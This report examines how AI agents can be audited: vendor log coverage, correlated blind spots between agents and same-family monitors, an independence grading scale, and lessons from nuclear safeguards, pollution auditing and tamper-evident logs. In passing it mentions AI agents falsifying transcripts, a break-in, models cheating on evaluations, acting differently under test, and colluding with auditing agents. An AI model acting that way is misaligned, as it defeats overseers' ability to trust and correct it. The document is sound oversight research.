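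Microsoft had changed its logging policy by then. In July 2023 it announced that customers on standard licences would get the email-access log and other detailed logs at no extra cost, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. It launched a company-wide security programme that November.

Free logs would not have been enough for most of the victims. The board heard that few organisations studied the email-access log closely, because it was so large, while the State Department had three years of experience writing rules for it. But the log was good evidence for customers who had it and could use it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated the hackers' access to email and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Investigators also used legal process to get evidence from outside Microsoft, a copy of a disk from the company whose servers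 the hackers had rented.

A vendor's log is most trustworthy when the vendor and the customer both want to catch the same intruder, as they do here. It is weaker evidence about the vendor's own mistakes, such as a stolen key or a faulty assistant. It is also weaker evidence about an AI agent, because the agent is the vendor's own product.

### What agent vendors record in 2026

At the end of March 2026, customers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had almost no official records of what it did. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their staff's Claude use. Anthropic told companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. The gap was large, but customers could plan around it because Anthropic had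 disclosed it.

Anthropic has since filled much of this gap. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* reports that the Compliance API has generally covered Cowork since August 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record for each session of Cowork or Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* adds that a beta version covers Claude's add-ins for Microsoft's office programs. The simpler audit log, which an administrator can download as a file, contains much less, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

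| Record | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-log export | Up to 180 days of events, with an identifier for each chat | Titles and contents of chats; all Cowork events |
| Compliance API, session records | Prompts, replies, tool calls, verified user, times | In the beta: Claude Code on the web or through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
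| Compliance API, activity feed | Logins and administrators' actions | Anything from before the customer switched it on |

A company could easily overlook the exclusions. If half its programmers use Claude Code through Amazon's cloud and half use it directly, its session records could look complete while covering only half the work. To notice the gap, the company would need its own list of who uses which version.

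Anthropic's descriptions of the session records do not mention the model's chain of thought. A customer may therefore see that an agent deleted a folder without seeing why.

Where the agent runs also affects what a customer can check. Harmonic Security reports that since July 2026 Cowork has run by default on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer, although existing desktop customers can keep running it on their own machines. A company can install its own recording software on an employee's laptop but not on Anthropic's servers. The change may well be safer, since a misbehaving agent is further from the employee's files, but it removes records that the customer controlled.

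The customer still has records from the systems the agent connects to. A company's file server, email system and bank each record what the agent opened, sent or paid. If the bank shows 212 payments and the agent's session records show 209, the company has found a gap. Hugging Face's log could have been used to check OpenAI's transcripts in the same way. These outside records are of little use for work that never leaves the vendor's computers.

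### Why a monitor can miss what the agent missed

Even if the logs are complete, they are too long for staff at most companies to read, so many companies will use a model to read them. The easiest choice is often another copy of the model that runs the agent.

Suppose an agent checks invoices and misses that a supplier has billed twice for the same delivery. A monitor built on the same model was trained on the same data, so it may miss the duplicate too. Instructions hidden in a supplier's document could also mislead both. The agent and monitor may also share software, such as the program that fetches documents. If that program cuts off long files, neither model receives the last page.

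Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula from probability to show how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the agent misses a fault, and assume that the monitor misses equally often. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is then:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the monitor each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. If ρ is 0.44, the second term adds 0.44 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 4 percentage points, and the total is about 5 percent. If ρ is 1, the total is 10 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent would miss 100. The monitor would catch 90 of those if its misses were independent of the agent's, about 50 if the correlation were 0.44, and none if it were 1.

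Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. For *n* equally correlated reviewers, the effective number of independent opinions is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 count as about two independent reviewers (9 ÷ 4.52). Even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.44).

This problem predates language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Two copies of a model may be even more likely to fail together, because they share nearly everything, while those programs had no code in common.

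### Measurements of correlated errors

The figure of nine judges comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli, who works at Apple, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander's correlation of 0.44 is higher because they calculated it from the rounded figure of two votes.

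All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 percent and well below the roughly 94 percent that independent judges of the same quality would have reached. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap.

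Judging sentences is very different from auditing agents. People also disagree about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings that several models share. Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and got similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two answers. That test is closer to a monitor's work, but it involves no tools, logs or deception.

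The correlation also ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 across pairs of models. If these correlations held for an agent and a monitor that each miss 10 percent of faults, 2.4 percent of faults would get past both with the least correlated pair and 6.4 percent with the most correlated. A company that buys its monitor from another vendor therefore can't assume that the monitor is independent of the agent.

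Later studies support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. Although the models come from three different companies, their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The correlations also aren't directly comparable with Kohli's, because they measure the size and direction of forecast errors.

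Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than the vendor's name. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and estimated how similar two models' answers were in structure by measuring how much smaller they became when compressed together instead of separately. After allowing for length, choice of characters, meaning and the models' general ability, they found that pairs with less structure in common chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten groups of test questions. The correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was modest, averaging −0.216, where 0 means no correlation and −1 a perfect one. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote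 than equally capable groups.

This method needs only the models' answers, so a customer could use it without asking a vendor what its model has in common with a competitor's. Vendors rarely disclose that, and two companies may have trained on much the same data without knowing it.

The effective number of judges can also mislead, because it concerns averages and majority votes. A company may prefer to investigate whenever any monitor raises an alarm. It then needs to know how many faults all the monitors miss, which correlations between pairs can't determine. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this point, which Taiko Toeda raised after repeating their calculations. Suppose nine monitors each miss 10 percent of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between each pair. If some faults escape every monitor and the rest are missed at random, all nine will miss 4.64 percent of faults. If faults instead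 vary smoothly in difficulty, all nine will miss only 0.94 percent. A company would have to test at least three monitors together to begin to tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Grades for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn their three kinds of independence into a scale. An auditor gets a grade from 0 to 3 for each.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor shares with the agent | Evidence: where the records come from |
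|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | A different vendor, model family and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness |
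| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI model, plus fixed rules that anyone can rerun | Records made inside hardware that proves what ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one of the three safeguards being graded. The overall grade is therefore 0 if the auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own account of its work, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If a vendor won't say what model its product uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

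The paper applies the scale to an imaginary procurement agent that compares orders, invoices and delivery receipts. An internal audit team checks the agent using the provider's logs and a second agent from the same model family. The team gets 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

The calculation covers four faults: hidden instructions in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditing agent. The provider's logs can reveal only the first two. For those, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a model from the same family is bound to share 90 percent of the agent's misses. The auditing agent catches nearly all the rest, or 9.9 percent of what the first agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports only 60 percent of what it finds. The audit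 therefore leads to reports of 5.9 percent (9.9 percent × 0.6) of the visible faults that the first agent missed, and it finds none of the rewritten logs or secret coordination.

Other arrangements do better or worse under the same assumptions:

| Who audits | With what | Three grades | Overall | Chance of exposing the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
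| Outside firm | Agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor | Different models and fixed rules, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team | Different models and fixed rules, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | A different vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm | Different models and fixed rules, hardware-backed records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

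These percentages come from a miss rate, a share of common misses and reporting rates that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements. They say nobody should quote the results as detection rates for a real system. When they varied the two assumptions behind the 5.9 percent figure, it ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The zeros are more robust because they follow from the assumption that an auditor can't detect tampering in a log that the operator can rewrite. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything a human auditor notices without the second agent.

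Companies often hire an outside firm when they want independence. In this model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family exposes the hardest fault 8.9 percent of the time, while an internal team with different tools and better records exposes it 51.6 percent of the time. The exact ratio depends on invented numbers, but an outsider with the same blind spots and the same logs can't see much more than an insider.

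### Is the lowest grade the right one?

The main reason to use the lowest grade is to stop an auditor from hiding a serious weakness behind two strengths. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the lowest grade with a simple average for each of the 64 possible combinations of grades. The average overrated the audit in 92.2 percent of combinations, and the lowest grade did so in 26.6 percent.

But the rule treats a 1 for principal as equal to a 1 for evidence, and the scale gives no basis for that. In the table above, the internal team with hardware-backed records has an overall grade of 1 and beats an outside firm with a grade of 2. The regulator's auditor exposes none of the hardest faults but also has a grade of 1, so anyone who saw only the overall grade would think its audit as good as the internal team's. The internal team's lead over the outside firm is uncertain, because it depends on how independent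 models from several vendors are. Under a more pessimistic assumption that the paper also tests, the team's figure drops from 51.6 to 30.6 percent, below the outside firm's 45.8.

The argument for the lowest grade also assumes an opponent who looks for the weakest point. That assumption fits a dishonest operator or a scheming agent, but the Copilot gap was an accident. No choice of grades would have revealed it, because the scale doesn't measure whether a log is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audits to publish all three grades alongside the overall one. A buyer would do better to read those three and the separate statement of what each record covers, and to treat an overall grade of 0 as a warning.

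### The case for a monitor from the same family

One advantage of a monitor from the agent's own model family is ability. A monitor has to understand what the agent did, and a less capable model from another vendor may not follow a long program or a complicated payment. If the agent runs on the best available model, monitoring it with a different one means accepting a worse monitor.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. Their main comparison used probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of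 false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent against 8.4. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so choosing a good pair mattered far more than choosing models from different families.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its monitor. Suppose an agent misses 10 percent of faults. A strong monitor from its own family misses 5 percent, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the agent's. A weaker monitor from another family misses 15 percent, with a correlation of 0.26. About 2.9 percent of faults would get past both the agent and the strong monitor, compared with about 4.3 percent for the agent and the weaker one. If both monitors missed 10 percent, choosing the one from the other family would reduce the share of faults that get past both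 agent and monitor by roughly one percentage point. These miss rates are invented, and Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work than when both judge fixed claims.

A monitor from the same model family is also easier to adopt, because the company already has a contract with the vendor and has checked its security. Using another vendor's monitor means sending the same confidential transcripts, which may include customers' data and trade secrets, to a second company. An open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids this, as Hugging Face found, but the company needs someone to run it.

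The vendor can also give its own monitor the agent's raw chain of thought, which it often won't show to customers or competitors. A monitor that can read the agent's plan has an advantage over one that sees only the result. But if the vendor runs the monitor, the customer depends on one company for the agent, the log and the warning that something has gone wrong. The customer could at least ask for the monitor's alarm rate and test the monitor with planted faults.

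A monitor from the same model family as the agent should judge the agent's work in a separate conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions, either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had apparently just done itself. Models were often more lenient toward the same action in the second case. In a simulation of leaked company documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when asked as a follow-up. In one programming test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it was presented as their own earlier work.

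Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably help. Starting a new conversation avoids this bias and takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't fill any gaps in the model's knowledge. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on actions produced by people or other models, where the bias is weak or absent. A monitor could pass such a test and then do worse on the agent it was bought to monitor.

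GPT-5.6 Sol judged some misconduct leniently for METR, which is a reason not to rely solely on a monitor from the agent's own family. A company could reasonably have a capable monitor from that family read everything in fresh conversations, have a model from another family read a sample, and use fixed rules wherever a rule can decide the matter. Ordinary software can compare two invoice numbers without any of a model's blind spots, but it will miss a fraud that nobody wrote a rule for.

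A company can check whether two models agree on false answers without knowing the right ones. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models each claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If both models accept both statements, they share an error. A company could similarly ask each of its monitors, in separate conversations, whether an action was authorised and whether it was unauthorised. This check catches only contradictions, so it would miss an unauthorised payment that both models consistently called authorised.

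Planted faults can catch those cases too. If a company puts 200 harmless duplicate invoices into its test system and the agent misses 20, the company can count how many of those 20 the monitor also misses. If the monitor misses 2, it is close to independent of the agent on this kind of fault, but if it misses 18, it adds very little. The vendor's log can't affect the count because the company knows where it put the invoices. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a larger study along these lines, because nobody has measured how often auditing agents miss the same faults as the agents they audit.

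## Nuclear inspection and pollution monitoring

Nuclear inspectors and pollution regulators were relying on other people's instruments and readings long before anyone monitored AI agents. Nuclear inspectors assume a plant's operator may cheat, so they have detailed rules for using the operator's equipment. Pollution regulators in India and China had fewer protections, and economists have measured how the reported figures changed when the rules changed.

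### Why nuclear inspectors share equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares how much material it has and where, and inspectors count and measure the material to check the declaration. A 2011 IAEA handbook requires inspectors to verify that countries' reports are both correct and complete. Earlier sections referred to completeness as "coverage".

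In 2009 the agency carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities. Between visits it relies on instruments that run unattended, and some of these belong to the plant. For example, one operator owns a network of 142 fixed neutron detectors around an area where it processes plutonium powder. The pattern of neutron counts changes when plutonium moves, and the inspectors use the same counts as the operator.

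The agency calls this joint use. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) gives several reasons for it. The operator's equipment may provide data that the agency could not easily get with its own. Sharing also saves money, disturbs the plant less and exposes fewer people to radiation. The agency's agreements with countries also require it to make full use of each country's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

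They also list reasons against sharing equipment. An operator who knows exactly how well a detector works can defeat it more easily, and outsiders may doubt conclusions that rest on shared equipment. The protection that sharing requires can also cost more than sharing saves.

### What the agency requires

The agency's security reviews assume that the adversary is the plant's operator, backed by its government, according to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008). This adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of any casing it damages.

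Operators find this frustrating and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. Without adequate protection, the agency's only valid answer when asked whether anyone had ever tampered with its data would be "I don't know."

A senior official must approve each joint-use arrangement, and specialists must study how someone could defeat the shared equipment. The agency then seals the equipment. The operator can open it only when an inspector is present, and only the agency can install software updates. By contrast, METR's evaluators at Anthropic work on the company's laptops.

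A neutron entering a detector's tube of helium gas produces a small electrical pulse. Anyone who could reach the cable that carries these pulses could add false ones or block real ones, so the detector and cable sit inside tamper-indicating enclosures, which show signs of damage if someone opens them. The cable leads to a sealed cabinet, where electronics count the pulses and a computer stores the result. A backup power supply covers short power cuts.

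The system then adds the time and a digital signature, a code calculated from the reading with a secret key. If someone changes the reading without the key, the signature no longer matches, so the reading can safely travel over unprotected cables. It is also encrypted if the operator isn't supposed to see it. At its headquarters in Vienna, the agency checks the signature and the time, and an inspector compares the reading with the operator's declaration.

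Tolk and colleagues report that in at least one installation, signed readings travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers. The agency can accept this because the host cannot change a signed reading without the agency noticing. The host could still delete a reading, but the agency would notice the gap if it knew when to expect readings.

How soon the signing happens matters a great deal. At one plant, the designers had run long, unprotected cables from the sensors to the electronics that digitised the signal. When someone noticed, workers had to fit several hundred metres of protective conduit with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had to check all the seals. Putting the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

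AI logs have the same weakness if a record passes through several programs before it is signed. Signing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified in July after the fact would only have protected the falsified versions from later changes.

### Seals, samples and the order of disclosure

The agency's seals range from simple single-use seals to electronic ones. One electronic seal closes a container with a loop of optical fibre and sends a pulse of light through the fibre about eight times a second. The seal records when anyone opens the loop, and it erases its secret keys if someone breaks into its housing. In 2009 inspectors removed and checked 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place.

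The agency often protects hard-to-reach material with two devices that work differently, such as a seal and a camera, so that one trick or fault can't defeat both. Ghanem and Al-Bander's substrate independence is the same idea applied to AI monitors.

Seals and signatures can't stop an operator from placing a radioactive source or shielding near a detector. The detector would then produce an accurate, correctly signed reading of conditions the operator had altered. The agency therefore takes its own measurements. For tanks of liquid, inspectors can connect a portable pressure gauge to the tank's probes in parallel with the operator's equipment. This gives them their own copy of the signal, but a fault in the probes would affect both copies.

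Samples avoid that problem. Inspectors take some of the material, seal it and send it to the agency's laboratory in Austria or another approved laboratory. In 2009 the agency analysed 539 samples. Instruments that measure material without altering it are typically accurate to within a few percent, while laboratory analysis is usually accurate to within 1 percent. The extra accuracy helps catch an operator who removes a little at a time over a long period. Inspectors also use the samples to check the accuracy of the operator's own instruments.

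The agency also avoids sharing its readings before the operator makes a declaration. Suppose a canister holds 10 kilograms of plutonium, but the agency's instrument reads 9.95. An operator who saw this could remove 50 grams, declare 9.95 kilograms and match the agency's figure. Doing this with 160 canisters would yield 8 kilograms, which the agency considers enough for a nuclear weapon. In 2009 the agency introduced a system that releases shared data automatically, but only after it has received and checked the operator's declaration.

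AI evaluators could copy this rule with very little effort. Before an evaluator tests a company's monitors, the company could write down how often it thinks they catch a misbehaving agent, so that it could not later adjust its claim to fit the result. By contrast, OpenAI read METR's drafts on the Hugging Face break-in before publishing its own report.

When an operator's instruments fail the agency's requirements, the agency may still use their readings as extra information and check whether they are consistent with its other evidence. AI evaluators could treat a company's unsupported statements the same way. Tolk and colleagues point out that good authentication also helps honest operators, because a simple data error in an unprotected system can put a legitimate plant under suspicion.

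### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Inspecting nuclear warheads is harder because the measurements are secret. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors will want proof that the sealed container holds one, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal how the warhead works. The UK government (2010), in a joint paper with Norway, noted that the host would have to manage access carefully. Inspectors would also have a duty not to learn anything that could help spread nuclear weapons.

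In 2007, the two countries began developing an information barrier that they wanted to be robust, simple and fairly cheap (Mykkeltveit, 2012). A detector measures the container, a closed electronic unit analyses the signal, and the inspectors see only the answer to an agreed question. The answer is a yes or no, which can confirm that the container holds a substantial quantity of the right grade of nuclear material without revealing exact figures (Chambers, *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, 2020).

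The host worries that the unit will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that it will give a positive result whatever it measures. If either side built it alone, the other would have good reason to refuse it, so engineers from Britain and Norway designed the hardware and software together. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they replaced real weapon material with cobalt-60, a radioactive material that isn't used to make warheads explode, so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely.

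The countries also rehearsed inspections with a mock-up weapon that contained a cobalt-60 source. In 2008 Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed country called Torland and hosted a visit from Britain, which played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. Luvanian inspectors monitored the dismantling of Torland's "weapon" in 2009. Norway and Britain swapped roles in 2010, so each team had some experience of both protecting secrets and questioning the equipment. The UK government's *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* records that a dry run in November 2008 was useful but left significant work to do.

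Joint design doesn't prove that the unit used for the measurement matches the design. The inspectors can't take that unit apart afterward, because it may still contain secret data. One way around this is for the host to supply several identical units and for the inspectors to choose at random which one to use for the measurement and which others to take apart.

Suppose there are ten units, and the inspectors use one and dismantle four. If the host has tampered with all ten, the inspectors will find out as soon as they open one. The host's best strategy is to tamper with two. The chance that the inspectors then measure with a tampered unit is 2 in 10, and the chance that the other tampered unit is not among the four they dismantle is 5 in 9. The host therefore has about an 11 percent chance of getting a tampered unit used without detection. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise tampering,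 which is hard with modern chips.

Progress has been slow. By 2015, two friendly governments had worked for eight years on a question that is simple by AI standards. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that work on the barrier continued from 2010 to 2015. The project had also run six exercises since 2013 with students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States, to study what gives people confidence in an inspection.

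An information barrier might still help with some disputes over redactions. Anthropic and an evaluator could jointly write a program that reads confidential data and publishes only whether an agreed figure is above a threshold. This approach would have helped less with METR's November assessment, where much of the redacted evidence was open to interpretation.

Other parts of the project would be easier to apply to AI. A developer and an evaluator could build a monitoring tool together on an open-weight model, as the engineers did with cobalt-60, and later use it on secret models. An evaluator could also choose at random, on the day of the inspection, which of a company's servers or logs to examine.

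### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

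The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
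- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

To measure how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had stayed in it. Auditors in that system reported only 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit for particulates (fine particles that pollute the air), while the colleges found 59 percent over it. The auditors put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. A reading slightly under the limit would have kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

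Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the trial.

Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They had good reason to, since the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or power of nearly 10 percent of the plants at least once. An AI evaluator can't expect the same response if its report leads to no penalty.

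Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised their timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if auditors weren't randomly assigned, a plant could still look for a lenient one, even if someone else paid the fee.

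Refusing payment, as METR does, therefore deals with only part of the problem the trial tackled. Assigning AI evaluators at random would also be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Repeat checks look more practical, since a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests.

### China's automatic air monitors

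Local officials in China used to control their own cities' air pollution readings, and bad figures could harm their careers. The national government then ended that control by introducing automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the switch to estimate how inaccurate the earlier figures were.

The study compared the pollution each city reported just before and just after the day it switched monitors. Real pollution changes with weather, traffic and industry, so it should not jump on the day a city changes its monitors. Cities switched on different days, so a single national event such as a holiday could not explain a jump in all of them. This is called a regression discontinuity design, and the study combined 654 of them.

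Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose 35 percent as soon as monitoring became automatic, and they stayed higher. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the old figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

The estimated jump varied between cities. The American Economic Association reports that it was positive in more than 70 percent of cities, but statistically significant in only 33. It interprets the results as evidence of widespread manipulation. Some of the increase may instead have occurred because the new machines measured more accurately than the old methods.

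Automatic monitors didn't end the cheating either. In 2016, officials in Xi'an blocked monitors' air intakes with cotton to lower the readings. Putting shielding in front of a neutron detector would lower its readings in a similar way.

| | Gujarat | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported pollution before | Auditors whom the plants chose and paid | Local officials |
| What changed | Who assigned, paid and checked the auditors | Who could alter the readings |
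| What stayed the same | Auditors still took the measurements | The government still ran the monitoring |
| Result | About 80 percent fewer false reports of compliance | Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent |

The Gujarat trial tests principal independence. The auditors took their own samples, so they could have reported the truth under either system, but many did so only when the plant no longer chose and paid them. The Chinese study is about evidence independence, because the government still measured its own air, yet the figures changed a lot when local officials lost control of them. The two results are in different units, so they can't show which kind of independence matters more.

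METR's November assessment of Anthropic was more like the Chinese case because it relied on the company's own benchmark scores, and changing how METR was paid would not have changed that.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors, like bank examiners, have a legal right of access. Theirs comes from treaties, so a country that shuts them out breaks an agreement with other governments. The operator of a nuclear facility accepts seals and escorted repairs because its government has agreed to inspections. Most AI evaluators have only the company's permission, and the company is usually free to refuse such measures.

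Inspectors also measure quantities with agreed definitions. Plutonium gives off radiation at known energies, and two competent laboratories should agree closely on how much a sample contains. AI evaluators often lack an agreed measure. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If a second evaluator repeated the test and got a very different figure, nobody could easily tell who had made a mistake. Gujarat's accuracy payments would not work without a reliable figure for comparison.

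Plutonium also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, while some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, the plant has 8 kilograms less, and nuclear accounting depends on that difference. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting what remains will not reveal the theft.

The methods fit better when the claim is about a quantity, such as how many agents ran, how long a monitor was switched off or how much computing power a training run used. Computer chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make in secret.

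Recent proposals for verifying international agreements on AI therefore focus on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how countries use large numbers of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The monitoring devices resemble the IAEA's sealed instruments and, like an information barrier, raise worries about leaks and false readings.

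Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker. Companies are already building the data centres that such an agreement would cover. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to equipment after it has been designed is expensive and may be impossible.

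## Technical checks on records from someone else's machines

A company that keeps its own records can still prove some things about them to an outsider who doesn't trust it. The least demanding method shows whether anyone has changed a log since a given moment. Special hardware can show which program wrote the log, and a newer kind of mathematical proof can show which model produced an answer. These methods all work only if the company sets them up before anything goes wrong.

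### A log with an outside witness

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A Merkle tree gives similar protection but makes individual entries quicker to check. The software fingerprints each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair. It repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, is left.

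Suppose an agent that pays invoices writes four entries, and the company sends the root to an outside witness that evening. A week later, an employee changes the payment in entry 3 from £9,000 to £900. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| | Fingerprint on the day | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: agent opens the invoice folder | 4c1 | 4c1 |
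| Entry 2: agent reads 40 invoices | a07 | a07 |
| Entry 3: agent pays £9,000 to a new account | e52 | 1bd |
| Entry 4: agent marks the job complete | 93f | 93f |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 6d8 | 6d8 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 2be | c70 |
| Root | f19 | 85a |

An employee who alters the log can recalculate every fingerprint so that the log looks consistent. But the witness still has the original fingerprint, f19, which doesn't match the altered log's fingerprint, 85a.

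The witness doesn't need to see the log. The root reveals practically nothing about the entries, so the company could publish it on a website or even send it to a competitor. Two witnesses are better than one because, by comparing roots, they would discover if a dishonest company had kept two versions of its log to show to different people. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the idea from certificate transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose false security certificates for websites.

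An overseer can check entry 3 without seeing the other three. The company supplies entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4 (93f) and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2 (6d8). The overseer computes the root from these and compares it with the witness's copy. Each time the log doubles in size, the company has to supply one more fingerprint, so checking one entry among a million takes about 20 fingerprints. A similar short proof shows that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added at the end.

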